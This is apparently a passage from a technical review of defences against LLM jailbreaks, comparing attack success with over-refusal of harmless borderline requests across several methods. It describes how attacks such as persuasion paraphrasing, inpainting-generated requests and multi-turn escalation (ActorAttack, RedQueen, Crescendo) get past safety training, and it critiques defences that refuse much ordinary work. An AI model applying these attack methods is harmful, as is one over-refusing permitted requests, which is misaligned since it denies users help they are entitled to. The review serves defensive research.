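Here D is the average difference, λ sets the strength of the perturbation (0.6 in the experiments), and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The mask M is 1 for the 30% of coordinates whose difference varies least from pair to pair, and 0 for the others. The rationale is that a stable difference is more likely to matter for refusal. That isn't obviously right, because a coordinate that never responds to harmfulness would also have a stable difference, of about zero.

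The second stage works while the model is in use. At each layer, a linear classifier estimates the probability that a request is borderline benign instead of plainly harmless:

P(a) = sigmoid(v · a + b),

where v and b are learned. If P exceeds a threshold P₀ close to zero, the program shifts the activations by the smallest amount that brings P down to the threshold:

a → a + [(logit(P₀) − v · a − b) / ‖v‖²] v.

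A request that merely sounds alarming should then look plainly harmless to the later layers, and the model should answer it.

The method is risky because the classifier never learns what a harmful request looks like. It only learns to separate borderline benign requests from plainly benign ones, and a harmful request probably looks more like the borderline ones. The paper says that the correction applies only to harmless requests that the model misjudges, but the rule doesn't guarantee this.

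The correction was tested by running the trained models with and without it. The attack, called the adaptive attack, combines a template with a random search over added tokens. The benign refusal rate is measured on 130 OR-Bench requests and includes indirect refusals.

| | Llama 3 | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign refusal, no correction (%) | 52.3 | 83.1 | 48.5 |
| Benign refusal, with correction (%) | 36.2 | 45.0 | 33.1 |
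| Adaptive attack, no correction (%) | 67.9 | 10.7 | 0 |
| Adaptive attack, with correction (%) | 13.8 | 26.4 | 0 |

The correction reduces benign refusals on all three models. On Mistral it also lets more attacks through, as expected from a method that makes suspicious requests look harmless, so part of the drop in refusals there comes from the model becoming more lenient. On Gemma it does not make this attack more successful. On Llama 3 it makes the attack far less successful, which is hard to explain from how the correction works. An appendix gives 30.8% for what appears to be the same test, so the 13.8% may be too low.

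The results without the correction show how strict the training stage made the models. Plots of Llama 3's activations before and after training suggest a likely reason. Borderline benign requests originally sat among the harmless ones, but training moved them to a region between the harmless and the harmful. A model that has to recognise harm without its usual signal may come to rely on cues that also appear in harmless requests.

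### A retest of ReFAT

Yi and colleagues also tested refusal training and ReFAT. The table gives their results in per cent, with attack success on HarmBench requests.

| Model | Benign refusal | GCG | PAIR | Human templates | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.0 | 20.8 | 62.4 | 5.2 | 91.8 |
| with refusal training | 18.6 | 12.6 | 40.3 | 2.5 | 87.4 |
| with targeted latent adversarial training | 44.6 | 0 | 11.3 | 0 | 12.9 |
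| with ReFAT | 29.2 | 0 | 23.9 | 0.7 | 88.1 |
| with LATPC | 26.2 or 36.2 | 0.6 | 17.0 | 0 | 13.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5 | 52.8 | 85.5 | 77.4 | 94.3 |
| with refusal training | 49.2 | 9.4 | 62.9 | 39.0 | 82.4 |
| with ReFAT | 45.7 | 13.8 | 72.3 | 43.4 | 96.9 |
| with LATPC | 45.0 | 0.6 | 37.7 | 14.5 | 26.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 13.1 | 6.3 | 68.6 | 13.2 | 24.5 |
| with refusal training | 23.1 | 2.5 | 59.7 | 10.7 | 18.2 |
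| with ReFAT | 23.8 | 0 | 56.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| with LATPC | 33.1 | 1.9 | 40.3 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.5 | 24.5 | 84.2 | 25.8 | 88.7 |
| with refusal training | 30.2 | 14.5 | 78.6 | 19.5 | 84.9 |
| with ReFAT | 31.0 | 21.4 | 81.1 | 23.9 | 85.5 |
| with LATPC | 29.7 | 13.8 | 73.6 | 11.3 | 79.2 |

(The paper gives LATPC's refusal rate on Llama 3 as 26.2% in its main results and 36.2% in the test of the correction. The reduction of 16.1 points that it reports for the correction fits 36.2%.)

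On Mistral, ReFAT loses its large advantage over refusal training. The two refuse similar shares of the benign requests (45.7% and 49.2%), but GCG succeeds slightly more often against ReFAT (13.8% against 9.4%), as do PAIR, the human templates and the adaptive attack. Refusal training also does slightly better on Qwen2, again with almost the same refusal rate. On Gemma, ReFAT does better against every attack, and its benign refusal rate is less than one percentage point higher. On Llama 3, ReFAT blocks more GCG and PAIR attacks than refusal training, but its benign refusal rate is over ten percentage points higher.

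ReFAT is only a baseline in this paper and may have been tuned less carefully than the paper's own method. Refusal training was also much more effective against GCG on Mistral than in the original experiments. The matched comparison by Yu and colleagues is still good evidence that removing the refusal feature can improve the trade-off, but the retest suggests that the gain is not reliable.

LATPC looks better than ReFAT on Mistral and Qwen2, where it refuses slightly fewer benign requests and blocks a larger share of every type of attack. On Gemma, it blocks more PAIR attacks but also refuses nine percentage points more benign requests, so it may just be stricter. On Llama 3, it refuses fewer benign requests than ReFAT if its correct refusal rate is 26.2%, but more if the rate is 36.2%. Both stages of LATPC also used other OR-Bench requests, which should help it on this test.

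Its resistance to the adaptive attack depends heavily on the requests. On Llama 3, the attack succeeded on 13.8% of HarmBench requests but on 63% of AdvBench requests. With the original model, it succeeded on 76% of AdvBench requests.

### Simulating jailbroken activations

LATPC alters activations during use only to reduce refusals. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) alter activations to make the language model refuse, without changing its weights. They train a small network that recognises activations typical of a jailbreak and pushes them towards those that precede a refusal.

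The network assigns a score f(a) to each activation vector a. Training gives high scores to activations on harmful requests that the model refuses, and lower scores to everything else. During use, the program climbs the slope of f for 20 steps:

a ← a + η ∇f(a),

where η is the step size. A separate penalty keeps the slope close to zero around harmless requests, so their activations should hardly move. Around jailbroken activations, training makes the slope steep.

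To train this without any jailbreak prompts, the authors have to produce jailbroken activations artificially. They look for 512 directions v that, when added at an early layer, cause large and consistent changes at a later one. They also push these directions to differ from each other. Adding one to the activations on a refused request gives

a_adv = a + Rv,

with the size R large enough to change the model's behaviour but not so large that it writes nonsense. On Llama 3, an average of 148 of the 512 directions made the model answer a given harmful request. Training then alternates between two steps. One adjusts the directions to find activations where the slope of f is shallow and the push is therefore weak, and the other adjusts f to make the slope there steeper.

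ReFAT removes one known direction, and targeted latent adversarial training searches for perturbations that produce a particular harmful answer. The variant discussed here searches for diverse perturbations without a target answer, which lets it cover more kinds of failure. When the search instead looked for activations that made the model begin with a fixed compliant phrase, the results covered fewer families of real jailbreaks and the defence was weaker. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that a target helps, but their untargeted search only had to stop the refusal and did not encourage diverse perturbations.

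Chen and colleagues compared their method with circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and AlphaSteer, an earlier method that also steers activations during use. They measured attack success using six attacks on HarmBench, graded by StrongREJECT, and benign refusals using borderline questions from OR-Bench, with GPT-4 counting the refusals. Each cell gives the benign refusal rate, then the average attack success rate, both in per cent.

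| Defence | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 / 14.9 | 1.7 / 59.7 | 4.6 / 33.3 |
| Circuit breakers | 49.0 / 3.9 | 83.3 / 5.4 | 35.5 / 5.7 |
| Latent adversarial training | 38.4 / 5.1 | 32.3 / 6.7 | 28.3 / 5.8 |
| AlphaSteer | 24.4 / 5.4 | 25.6 / 5.9 | 25.5 / 4.5 |
| The new method | 16.6 / 4.0 | 20.7 / 5.3 | 23.3 / 4.5 |

These refusal rates are far higher than those in the original papers. Zou and colleagues found that Mistral with circuit breakers refused 3.4% of ordinary WildChat requests, whereas here it refuses 83.3% of the borderline ones. A program that refused 83.3% of all requests at random would cut average attack success from 59.7% to about 10%, not much worse than the 5.4% that circuit breakers achieve. Circuit breakers don't block most ordinary requests, as random refusal would, but they make the model close to useless for someone whose harmless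 questions sound alarming.

Tests of capability hardly register this. Mistral's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 43.0% originally and 42.8% with circuit breakers.

The new method and circuit breakers have almost the same attack success rates on Llama 3 and Mistral, so their refusal rates can be compared directly. The new method refuses a third as many borderline requests as circuit breakers on Llama 3 and a quarter as many on Mistral. It also has lower attack success and refusal rates than latent adversarial training on all three models. Its lead over AlphaSteer on Qwen is small.

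The comparison favours the new method in one respect, because its training data included 500 OR-Bench questions as examples of what not to refuse. The paper describes removing training prompts that overlap with HarmBench but does not mention doing the same for the OR-Bench test questions. The original versions of circuit breakers and latent adversarial training use no OR-Bench data, so some of the gap may be due to these examples rather than to the way the new method simulates jailbreaks. The size of the gap is also uncertain, since Yi and colleagues found that Llama 3 with circuit breakers refused only 13.3% of their OR-Bench sample.

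The developer can change the strength of the push without retraining because the push happens during use. Chen and colleagues varied the number of steps from 2 to 64, which gives a trade-off curve for each of the three models. On all three, more steps meant fewer successful attacks but more benign refusals, and the extra protection became small beyond roughly 16 to 32 steps.

The paper also reports a test in which GCG searched against the defended Mistral model. GCG's success rate rose from 7.1% to 12.6%, and to 15.5% when the search also looked for text that would be hard for the steering network to correct. Both figures are far below the 63.3% on the undefended model, though they cover only one attack. According to the paper, requests in a cipher may produce activations that adding a single direction cannot correct. The defence is also a separate program, so anyone who runs their own copy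 of the model can leave it out.

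## MixAT: earlier methods retested with one set of attacks

Most results so far come from papers that each used their own attacks, judges and benign requests. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) evaluated R2D2, CAT and latent adversarial training on the same attacks and the same two benign tests. It also introduced a method of the same name, which rewrites a harmful request to make it persuasive, perturbs the rewritten text in embedding space, and trains the model to refuse the result.

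### Perturbing a paraphrase

CAT searches the embeddings close to a harmful request's original wording. If an attacker rewrites the whole request, its embeddings may be far outside that region, so MixAT starts its search from a rewritten request.

The rewriting comes from PAP (persuasive adversarial prompts), an attack in which a second language model rephrases the request using a persuasion technique. The attacker needs only a chat window and that second model. According to *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), the PAP researchers identified forty techniques and grouped them into thirteen strategies, such as appeals to authority, emotion or urgency. MixAT picks one of these techniques at random.

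Let R(x) be the set of paraphrases of a harmful request x. MixAT trains against the set

{ x′ + δ : x′ ∈ R(x), ‖δ‖ ≤ ε },

where δ is a perturbation of the embeddings that a ten-step gradient search finds, as in CAT. The losses and the UltraChat retain data also follow CAT. A mixing ratio α sets the share of training batches that start from paraphrases, with the rest starting from the plain request. The default is 0.5, and at α = 0 the method is simply CAT.

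The comparison includes two simpler methods. PAP-AT trains only on unperturbed paraphrases. DualAT trains on paraphrases in some batches and on perturbed plain requests in others, but never perturbs a paraphrase. If MixAT does better than DualAT, the gain comes from applying both attacks to the same request, not just from training on both. A stronger version, MixAT with GCG, takes a tenth of its training samples from GCG and perturbs those too.

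MixAT took 4 hours to train a 7-billion-parameter model on two A100 GPUs, compared with 6 hours 40 minutes for CAT, mainly because it ran for 300 steps instead of 760. The paraphrases cost less than a dollar. Adding GCG raised the training time on a single H200 GPU from about 2 hours to 16.

### Seven attacks on Zephyr

Dékány and colleagues tested each model with direct requests, PAP, TAP, PAIR, AutoDAN, GCG and human templates. They propose the at-least-one attack success rate over all seven as the main measure.

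Against R2D2, GCG never succeeded and PAIR succeeded on only 7.5% of requests, but PAP succeeded on 65.0% and human templates on 45.0%. At least one attack succeeded on 77.5% of requests, a much harsher result than the 21.1% average over the seven conditions.

The table gives the results for Zephyr-7B in per cent. The refusal rates are calculated from the paper's compliance rates, and the averages from its figures for the seven conditions. The harmless commands are the 40 that Xhonneux and colleagues wrote.

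| Model | XSTest refusal | Refusal of harmless commands | Average attack success | At-least-one attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 1.2 | 0 | 90.0 | 100 |
| with R2D2 | 66.4 | 70.0 | 21.1 | 77.5 |
| with CAT | 49.2 | 2.5 | 20.0 | 70.0 |
| with latent training, divergence penalty | 6.8 | 5.0 | 57.9 | 97.5 |
| with latent training, interleaved fine-tuning | 61.6 | 55.0 | 18.6 | 52.5 |
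| with PAP-AT | 6.0 | 2.5 | 22.1 | 77.5 |
| with DualAT | 52.8 | 15.0 | 6.1 | 22.5 |
| with MixAT | 26.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 15.0 |
| with MixAT and GCG | 43.6 | 7.5 | 2.1 | 7.5 |

R2D2, CAT, PAP-AT and latent training with interleaved fine-tuning look equally safe by average attack success rate, which is about 20% for each. But the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeds ranges from 52.5% to 77.5% across these methods.

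### Which points are on the frontier?

Five of the nine operating points are off the frontier for XSTest refusals and at-least-one attack success. MixAT does better on both measures than R2D2, CAT, DualAT and latent training with interleaved fine-tuning. PAP-AT does better on both than latent training with the divergence penalty, although it refuses only two fewer of the 250 safe questions. The four points on the frontier are the undefended model, PAP-AT, MixAT and MixAT with GCG.

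The two latent-trained models used the same method but traded robustness against compliance differently. With the divergence penalty, the model answered nearly everything, including the harmful requests. The model with interleaved fine-tuning resisted about half of the harmful requests but also refused most XSTest prompts. Dékány and colleagues had to train both models themselves because nobody had released a latent-trained Zephyr, and they found that any gain in robustness noticeably reduced compliance and capability. The model with interleaved fine-tuning scored 22.9% on MMLU, where guessing would get 25%, so these results are probably not the best that latent training can do on Zephyr.

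A harsher test of the earlier methods is to compare them with random refusal. Suppose a program refused a random 22.5% of all requests, however they were disguised. It would bring Zephyr's at-least-one rate down to 77.5%, the same as R2D2's, while raising XSTest refusals to only 23.4%, compared with R2D2's 66.4%. By refusing more requests, the program would also match CAT's attack success with 30.8% XSTest refusals instead of 49.2%, and that of latent training with interleaved fine-tuning with 48.1% instead of 61.6%. No real program could do this, because it would have to recognise a request through every paraphrase. Still, these three methods blocked a larger share of borderline benign requests than of harmful ones. MixAT easily passes this test, since the program would need to refuse 85.2% of XSTest to match its attack success.

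CAT refused half of XSTest but only one of the 40 harmless commands. MixAT and PAP-AT also refused one command each, while R2D2 complied with just 30% of them. If refusals were measured with these commands, MixAT's much lower attack success would put CAT and PAP-AT off the frontier, leaving only the undefended model and the two versions of MixAT on it.

MixAT still does better than the earlier methods if we leave out PAP, a test attack that it also trains on. PAP never succeeded against MixAT, so MixAT's at-least-one rate would stay at 15.0%. R2D2's rate would still be at least 45.0%, because human templates alone achieve that, and CAT's would be at least 42.5%. Training on PAP presumably also helps against TAP and PAIR, which rewrite requests too, but a developer would want that kind of generalisation.

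### How much can 40 requests show?

Each model was tested on the same 40 harmful requests, the first 40 in HarmBench's test set that do not concern copyright, so all the attack figures are multiples of 2.5 points. MixAT's 15.0% therefore means that attacks succeeded on six requests, compared with nine for DualAT (22.5%) and three for MixAT with GCG (7.5%).

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual error bars, based on the central limit theorem, for small tests like this one. It found Bayesian intervals and better-suited frequentist ones much more reliable. One frequentist option is the Wilson interval. For a share p of n requests, it is

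[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives 7% to 29% for MixAT, 3% to 20% for MixAT with GCG, and 12% to 38% for DualAT. These ranges overlap a good deal, so the order of the three could be due to chance. The ranges for CAT (55% to 82%), R2D2 (63% to 88%) and latent training with interleaved fine-tuning (38% to 67%) all lie above MixAT's.

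A larger test supports the comparison with CAT. Dékány and colleagues repeated five of the conditions on all 240 requests that do not concern copyright. They left out human templates and GCG, which would have taken six days per model. At least one attack succeeded on 6.7% of requests against MixAT and 56.2% against CAT. These five had never succeeded against MixAT on the first 40 requests, so the small sample somewhat understated its vulnerability.

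The intervals reflect only the choice of requests, but the attacks also involve chance. In three runs against the same CAT model with the same requests, the at-least-one rate over five attacks was 70%, 40% and 55%, and PAIR's rate ranged from 5.0% to 42.5%. The main table uses the run with the highest rate, which makes CAT look worse than it is on average. MixAT's rate stayed between 12.5% and 17.5%.

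Training adds the most uncertainty to the benign refusal rates. Three MixAT runs that differed only in random seed refused 11.6%, 26.0% and 37.2% of XSTest, although all three had an at-least-one rate of 12.5% in that comparison. The authors don't know why the refusal rates vary so much. The main table shows the middle run, which is fair to MixAT, but it has only one run for most other methods. A gap of ten or even twenty points in XSTest refusals between two methods may therefore be due to the seed alone.

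In the main table, all the models trained for the paper were compressed to 4 bits per weight to save memory. MixAT and CAT are easier to compare without compression during training or testing, because they then refused similar shares of XSTest, 45.2% and 49.2%. Their at-least-one rates were 22.5% and 90.0%, so MixAT broke on a quarter as many harmful requests at about the same benign refusal rate. However, MixAT's 45.2% refusal rate is well above the 26.0% in the main table.

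### The mixing ratio

MixAT trains Zephyr with eleven values of α, from 0 to 1. These runs show more about the method than any single row of the main table does.

| Share of paraphrases (α) | MixAT: XSTest refusal (%) | MixAT: at-least-one attack success (%) | DualAT: XSTest refusal (%) | DualAT: at-least-one attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.4 | 75.0 | 54.4 | 75.0 |
| 0.1 | 42.4 | 22.5 | 48.8 | 47.5 |
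| 0.2 | 47.6 | 20.0 | 52.0 | 72.5 |
| 0.3 | 58.8 | 10.0 | 38.0 | 65.0 |
| 0.4 | 40.8 | 12.5 | 48.8 | 37.5 |
| 0.5 | 26.0 | 15.0 | 52.8 | 22.5 |
| 0.6 | 54.4 | 5.0 | 50.4 | 27.5 |
| 0.7 | 37.2 | 20.0 | 50.4 | 15.0 |
| 0.8 | 13.6 | 12.5 | 39.6 | 20.0 |
| 0.9 | 46.4 | 7.5 | 39.2 | 32.5 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 12.5 | 6.0 | 77.5 |

At α = 0 both methods are CAT on MixAT's shorter schedule, and at α = 1 DualAT is PAP-AT. The shorter schedule doesn't explain MixAT's robustness, because the run at α = 0 also used it and had an at-least-one rate of 75.0%. Starting a tenth of the batches from paraphrases cut that rate to 22.5%.

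MixAT resisted more attacks than DualAT at eight of the nine intermediate ratios. Its at-least-one rate averaged 13.9% over those nine, against 37.8% for DualAT. Perturbing the paraphrases therefore seems to help, which could not be concluded from the main table alone. The average refusal rates are much closer, at 40.8% for MixAT and 46.7% for DualAT. In the main table MixAT refused half as many safe questions as DualAT, but that gap is mostly specific to α = 0.5.

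Dékány and colleagues conclude that the ratio has no significant effect on utility. Multiple-choice scores barely changed, but XSTest refusals ranged from 6.4% to 58.8%, with no clear trend across ratios. Much of this range could be due to variation between seeds.

The run at α = 1 refused 6.4% of XSTest and had an at-least-one rate of 12.5%, both lower than at the default setting. Its refusal rate was almost the same as PAP-AT's, and its attack success was about a sixth of PAP-AT's. Neither model was trained on plainly worded harmful requests. Training on such requests may be what teaches a model to refuse XSTest questions, which are similarly short and blunt. PAP-AT also refused less of XSTest than CAT did on all six base models in the paper, which fits this explanation.

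However, the α = 1 model complied with 7.5% of direct harmful requests, while the α = 0.5 model complied with none. The α = 1 model also comes from a single run, picked out of ten in hindsight, and MixAT tests this setting only on Zephyr. Repeating the experiment with several seeds and on other models would take little compute and be well worth doing.

### Does the ranking hold on other models?

The table gives the XSTest refusal rate and then the at-least-one attack success rate for five other base models, both in per cent.

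| Defence | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 / 90.0 | 0.8 / 100 | 1.2 / 100 | 0.8 / 100 | 5.6 / 100 |
| CAT | 51.6 / 82.5 | 47.6 / 92.5 | 58.0 / 82.5 | 31.2 / 95.0 | 26.8 / 82.5 |
| Latent training, public model | 36.4 / 40.0 | – | – | – | – |
| Latent training, retrained | 15.6 / 67.5 | 21.2 / 75.0 | – | – | – |
| PAP-AT | 15.6 / 70.0 | 28.4 / 85.0 | 8.0 / 100 | 14.8 / 100 | 7.6 / 67.5 |
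| DualAT | 67.2 / 37.5 | – | – | – | – |
| MixAT | 60.0 / 25.0 | 59.6 / 15.0 | 52.8 / 7.5 | 44.8 / 52.5 | 40.8 / 12.5 |
| MixAT with GCG | 52.4 / 15.0 | 53.2 / 5.0 | – | – | – |

On every model, one of the two versions of MixAT has the lowest share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded, usually by a wide margin. Its weakest result is on Mistral, where that share is still more than half.

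MixAT's low refusal rate on Zephyr did not carry over to the other five models, where it refused between 40.8% and 60.0% of XSTest and refused more than CAT on four. On Llama 3, MixAT refused 60.0%, while the public latent-trained model from Sheshadri and colleagues refused 36.4%. More attacks succeeded against the latent-trained model (40.0% versus 25.0%), so neither model is better on both measures. This puts latent training on the frontier for Llama 3, though it was not on the frontier for Zephyr.

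The Llama 3 frontier consists of the undefended model, the two latent-trained models and MixAT with GCG. MixAT without GCG is not on it because the GCG version was better on both measures, and PAP-AT misses it by a single harmful request. On Qwen2.5-14B, the frontier consists of the undefended model, latent training and MixAT with GCG. On Qwen2.5-32B, where neither latent training nor the GCG version was tested, only the undefended model and MixAT are on it. CAT is on the frontier only for Mistral, where it barely reduced attack success.

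PAP-AT is much less consistent on other models than on Zephyr. On Mistral and Qwen2.5-32B, at least one attack still succeeded on every request, so the extra refusals brought no improvement by this measure. Paraphrases seem to provide reliable protection only when combined with the perturbations.

The public latent model refused none of the 40 harmless commands but scored 36.4% on XSTest, which confirms that a low refusal rate on ordinary requests is a poor predictor of the rate on borderline ones. MixAT on Llama 3 refused 15.0% of the commands, and CAT refused 35.0%.

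The public latent model is on the Llama 3 frontier, but a mix of two other models would perform about as well. Suppose a system sent 68% of requests to MixAT with GCG and the rest to the undefended model, always treating the same request in the same way. It would refuse about 36% of XSTest, and its at-least-one rate would be about 39%, practically the same as the latent model's. Like the random refuser, this system is only a point of comparison, but it suggests that latent training adds little to what the other models already offer.

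### The claim of a superior trade-off

Dékány and colleagues claim that MixAT has the best trade-off between robustness and utility and outperforms the other methods on both. Whether this is true depends on what counts as utility. Their capability tests mostly support the claim. For example, Llama 3 trained with MixAT scored 80.4% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, slightly more than the original model's 79.1%.

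MixAT lowered MT-Bench scores more than the other methods compared here. On the paper's scale of 0 to 100, Llama 3 fell from 73.3 to 55.6 with MixAT, compared with 65.7 for CAT and 67.3 for the public latent-trained model. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 85.3 to 62.3 with MixAT, while the latent-trained version scored 82.6. Together with the XSTest results, these scores show that MixAT makes most models very robust but much less helpful. At a given refusal rate, the share of harmful prompts on which at least one attack succeeds is clearly lower with MixAT than with CAT, but the results don't support calling MixAT better in both robustness and helpfulness.

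The authors also found a cheap way to get more than one operating point from a training run. MixAT and CAT leave the original weights W₀ alone and train two small matrices, A and B, whose product they add. Multiplying this addition by a constant λ gives

W = W₀ + λAB,

so λ = 0 restores the original model, λ = 1 is the model as trained, and values in between are milder versions. On Zephyr, attack success fell as λ rose, and it fell faster for MixAT than for CAT. MixAT's utility was similar or better throughout. Above λ = 1 both models began to lose utility through over-refusal, and for MixAT the best range was 0.5 to 1.

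This is close to the fair test that most papers lack, because it compares two curves instead of two points. The obvious next step would be to scale down MixAT on Llama 3 until it refuses 36.4% of XSTest, then check whether its attack success is below the latent model's 40.0%. The paper tests this scaling only on Zephyr.

The MixAT paper also tested whether the attacks need to adapt as training proceeds, using a static version that prepared all its attacks in advance against the original model. On Zephyr, the refusal rate barely changed, but the at-least-one rate rose from 15.0% to 25.0%. On Llama 3, the at-least-one rate rose from 25.0% to 55.0%, while refusals fell from 60.0% to 44.0%. The static version lost a lot of robustness in exchange for fewer refusals, and the public latent model does better on both measures.

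### An attack outside the set

The share of requests broken by at least one attack depends on which attacks are tried, and adding an attack can never lower it. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) retested the public Llama 3 version of MixAT with GCG on 100 harmful requests. GCG, PAIR, repeated direct requests, and random changes to spelling and word order each succeeded on 1% to 4% of requests, so together they broke at most 10%.

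The researchers then added inpainting, which succeeded on 77%. This attack uses LLaDA, the model that fills in masked words. The attacker gives LLaDA the beginning of a harmful answer, and LLaDA fills in a request that could plausibly have come before it. The attacker doesn't need access to the target's weights but must be able to send it many requests. The number of attempts doesn't explain the result, because the random changes had about as many attempts (1,000 against 1,024) and succeeded on only 2%.

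With inpainting included, the at-least-one rate was 94% for the public latent model and 88% for a modified version of CAT. MixAT with GCG still had a lower rate than both, but its protection is clearly much narrower than its 15.0% rate in the original test suggests. On Qwen2.5-14B, its rate rose from 5.0% in the original test to 75%.

Hu and colleagues think MixAT fails against inpainting because it trains on attacks tailored to one model, while inpainting finds natural requests that tend to work on many models. That explanation fits GCG better than PAP, whose paraphrases are also natural text. Their own method, DAT, applies CAT to prompts from LLaDA, using the 16 that worked best for each harmful request. On Llama 3 it had an at-least-one rate of 36% and refused 53.6% of XSTest, while MixAT with GCG refused 54.4%. The refusal rates are nearly equal, so greater strictness can't explain DAT's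 lead. But DAT had trained on inpainting, the attack that decided the comparison. If inpainting were left out of the test, DAT's at-least-one rate would be at least 8%, no clear improvement on MixAT with GCG.

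## X-Boundary: adding borderline benign requests to the training objective

Most of the methods so far preserve normal behaviour by training on general conversations from UltraChat. X-Boundary, an extension of circuit breakers, also trains on borderline benign requests and adds a loss that separates them from refused ones. Lu and colleagues developed it while defending models against multi-turn jailbreaks, which spread a harmful request over several messages. Circuit breakers retrained against these jailbreaks blocked most of them but made Llama 3 refuse about a third of borderline benign requests.

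### Why circuit breakers catch harmless requests

Circuit breakers turn the activations on harmful text away from their original direction. If the activations on a harmless question, such as one about the health effects of a drug, lie among the harmful ones, training will disrupt them too. Lu and colleagues think this happens. They plotted activations from layer 10 of Llama 3 after each of four kinds of safety training, including circuit breakers, and each time some of the borderline benign examples lay among the harmful ones.

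The plots are only suggestive because they use t-SNE, which reduces thousands of dimensions to two and tends to keep close neighbours together but can distort larger distances. Still, Yi and colleagues saw a similar shift in LATPC's plots, and *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also approaches the problem through the boundary between requests that a model treats as safe and unsafe.

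### Three losses

X-Boundary keeps the retain loss and the rerouting loss of the original circuit breakers, but renames the rerouting loss the erase loss. It adds borderline benign requests with helpful answers to the retained text, which also includes UltraChat conversations and refusals of harmful requests.

The new loss uses pairs of examples. One is a harmful request with a refusal, s, and the other is a borderline benign request with a helpful answer, b. With a₀ again standing for the original model's activations and a for those of the model in training, the loss is

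L_separate = max(0, cos(a(s), a₀(b))).

The separation loss is zero once the two sets of activations are at right angles. It moves refusals rather than harmful answers because the erase and retain losses together push most harmful activations towards those of refusals. Moving the refusal activations therefore changes where most harmful activations end up.

The retain loss also tries to keep the refusals where they were, so it works against the separation loss. A schedule balances the two. At step t, the total is

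L = α(1 − t/β)(L_erase + L_separate) + α(t/β) L_retain,

where α and β are constants. On Llama 3, β is 300 and training lasts 180 steps, so the weight on retention rises from almost nothing to 0.6α while the weight on the other two losses falls from α to 0.4α.

For its borderline examples, X-Boundary samples 500 requests from OR-Bench's full set, filters out overlaps with the benchmark's test questions, and uses GPT-4o to write the answers. It tunes the number of examples for each model, using 500 for Llama 3, 200 for Mistral and 100 for Qwen2.5-7B.

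### Five defences against three multi-turn attacks

Lu and colleagues compared X-Boundary with four other defences, each retrained on multi-turn data. Refusal training used 1,680 dialogues in which the model should refuse. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) taught the model to prefer those refusals to harmful answers. Gradient ascent made harmful answers less probable by increasing the model's loss on them. The circuit breakers were trained on extra harmful answers, which Lu and colleagues had obtained by running multi-turn attacks on another model.

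The three test attacks require only a chat window. In ActorAttack, the attacker asks about people and things connected with a harmful goal and moves closer to it with each message. In RedQueen, the attacker poses as someone trying to prevent harm. In Crescendo, a second language model gradually escalates the conversation and adapts to the replies. The training dialogues came from ActorAttack, so only RedQueen and Crescendo test whether the protection carries over to other multi-turn attacks.

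The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in per cent. The last column is the plain average of the four benign refusal rates.

| Defence | ActorAttack | RedQueen | Crescendo | XSTest refusal | OKTest refusal | OR-Bench refusal | PHTest refusal | Average refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 25.0 | 34.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 13.7 | 9.4 |
| Refusal training | 19.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 27.2 | 42.3 | 22.0 | 57.3 | 37.2 |
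| DPO | 17.5 | 5.0 | 14.0 | 20.0 | 28.3 | 17.3 | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 38.5 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 35.3 | 18.6 |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 23.6 | 27.7 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 34.8 |
| X-Boundary | 16.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 28.7 | 14.8 |

X-Boundary refuses fewer harmless requests than circuit breakers on every test set, and its average refusal rate is 20 points lower. Weaker resistance to attacks can't explain this difference, because ActorAttack and Crescendo succeed equally often against both methods, and RedQueen's success rates differ by half a point.

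X-Boundary still adds some benign refusals. Its refusal rate on PHTest is twice the original model's, although its rate on OR-Bench is no higher. The borderline training examples also came from OR-Bench, so that test is the least independent of the four.

Circuit breakers almost quadrupled the average refusal rate, but Llama 3's MMLU score fell only from 68.3% to 67.7%.

Refusal training also looks much worse here than in the experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, where it added no benign refusals on Llama 3. Those experiments used ordinary harmless requests and single-turn training data, and either difference could have affected the results.

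### Qwen and Mistral

The match is slightly less exact on the other two models. Each cell gives the average benign refusal rate over the four sets, then ActorAttack's success rate, both in per cent.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 / 76.0 | 12.1 / 70.0 |
| Refusal training | 46.7 / 21.0 | 45.9 / 37.5 |
| DPO | 22.8 / 38.0 | 30.5 / 44.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 70.4 / 38.0 | 49.0 / 24.0 |
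| Circuit breakers | 31.0 / 15.5 | 45.6 / 15.0 |
| X-Boundary | 11.9 / 17.5 | 19.8 / 16.0 |

ActorAttack's success rate is two percentage points higher against X-Boundary than against circuit breakers on Qwen, and one point higher on Mistral. The reported rates are all multiples of half a point, which suggests that 200 harmful requests were tested, so the gaps are four requests on Qwen and two on Mistral. Either gap could easily be due to chance. But RedQueen and Crescendo also succeed more often against X-Boundary on both models, by two to four points, so X-Boundary probably lets through slightly more attacks.

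X-Boundary therefore doesn't strictly dominate circuit breakers, and both are on the frontier for these two models, but X-Boundary gives up relatively little robustness for a large drop in refusals. Suppose a system randomly sent some requests to Qwen with circuit breakers and the rest to the original Qwen. To lower its average refusal rate to X-Boundary's 11.9%, it would have to send 84% of requests to the original model, and ActorAttack would then succeed about 66% of the time, compared with 17.5% against X-Boundary.

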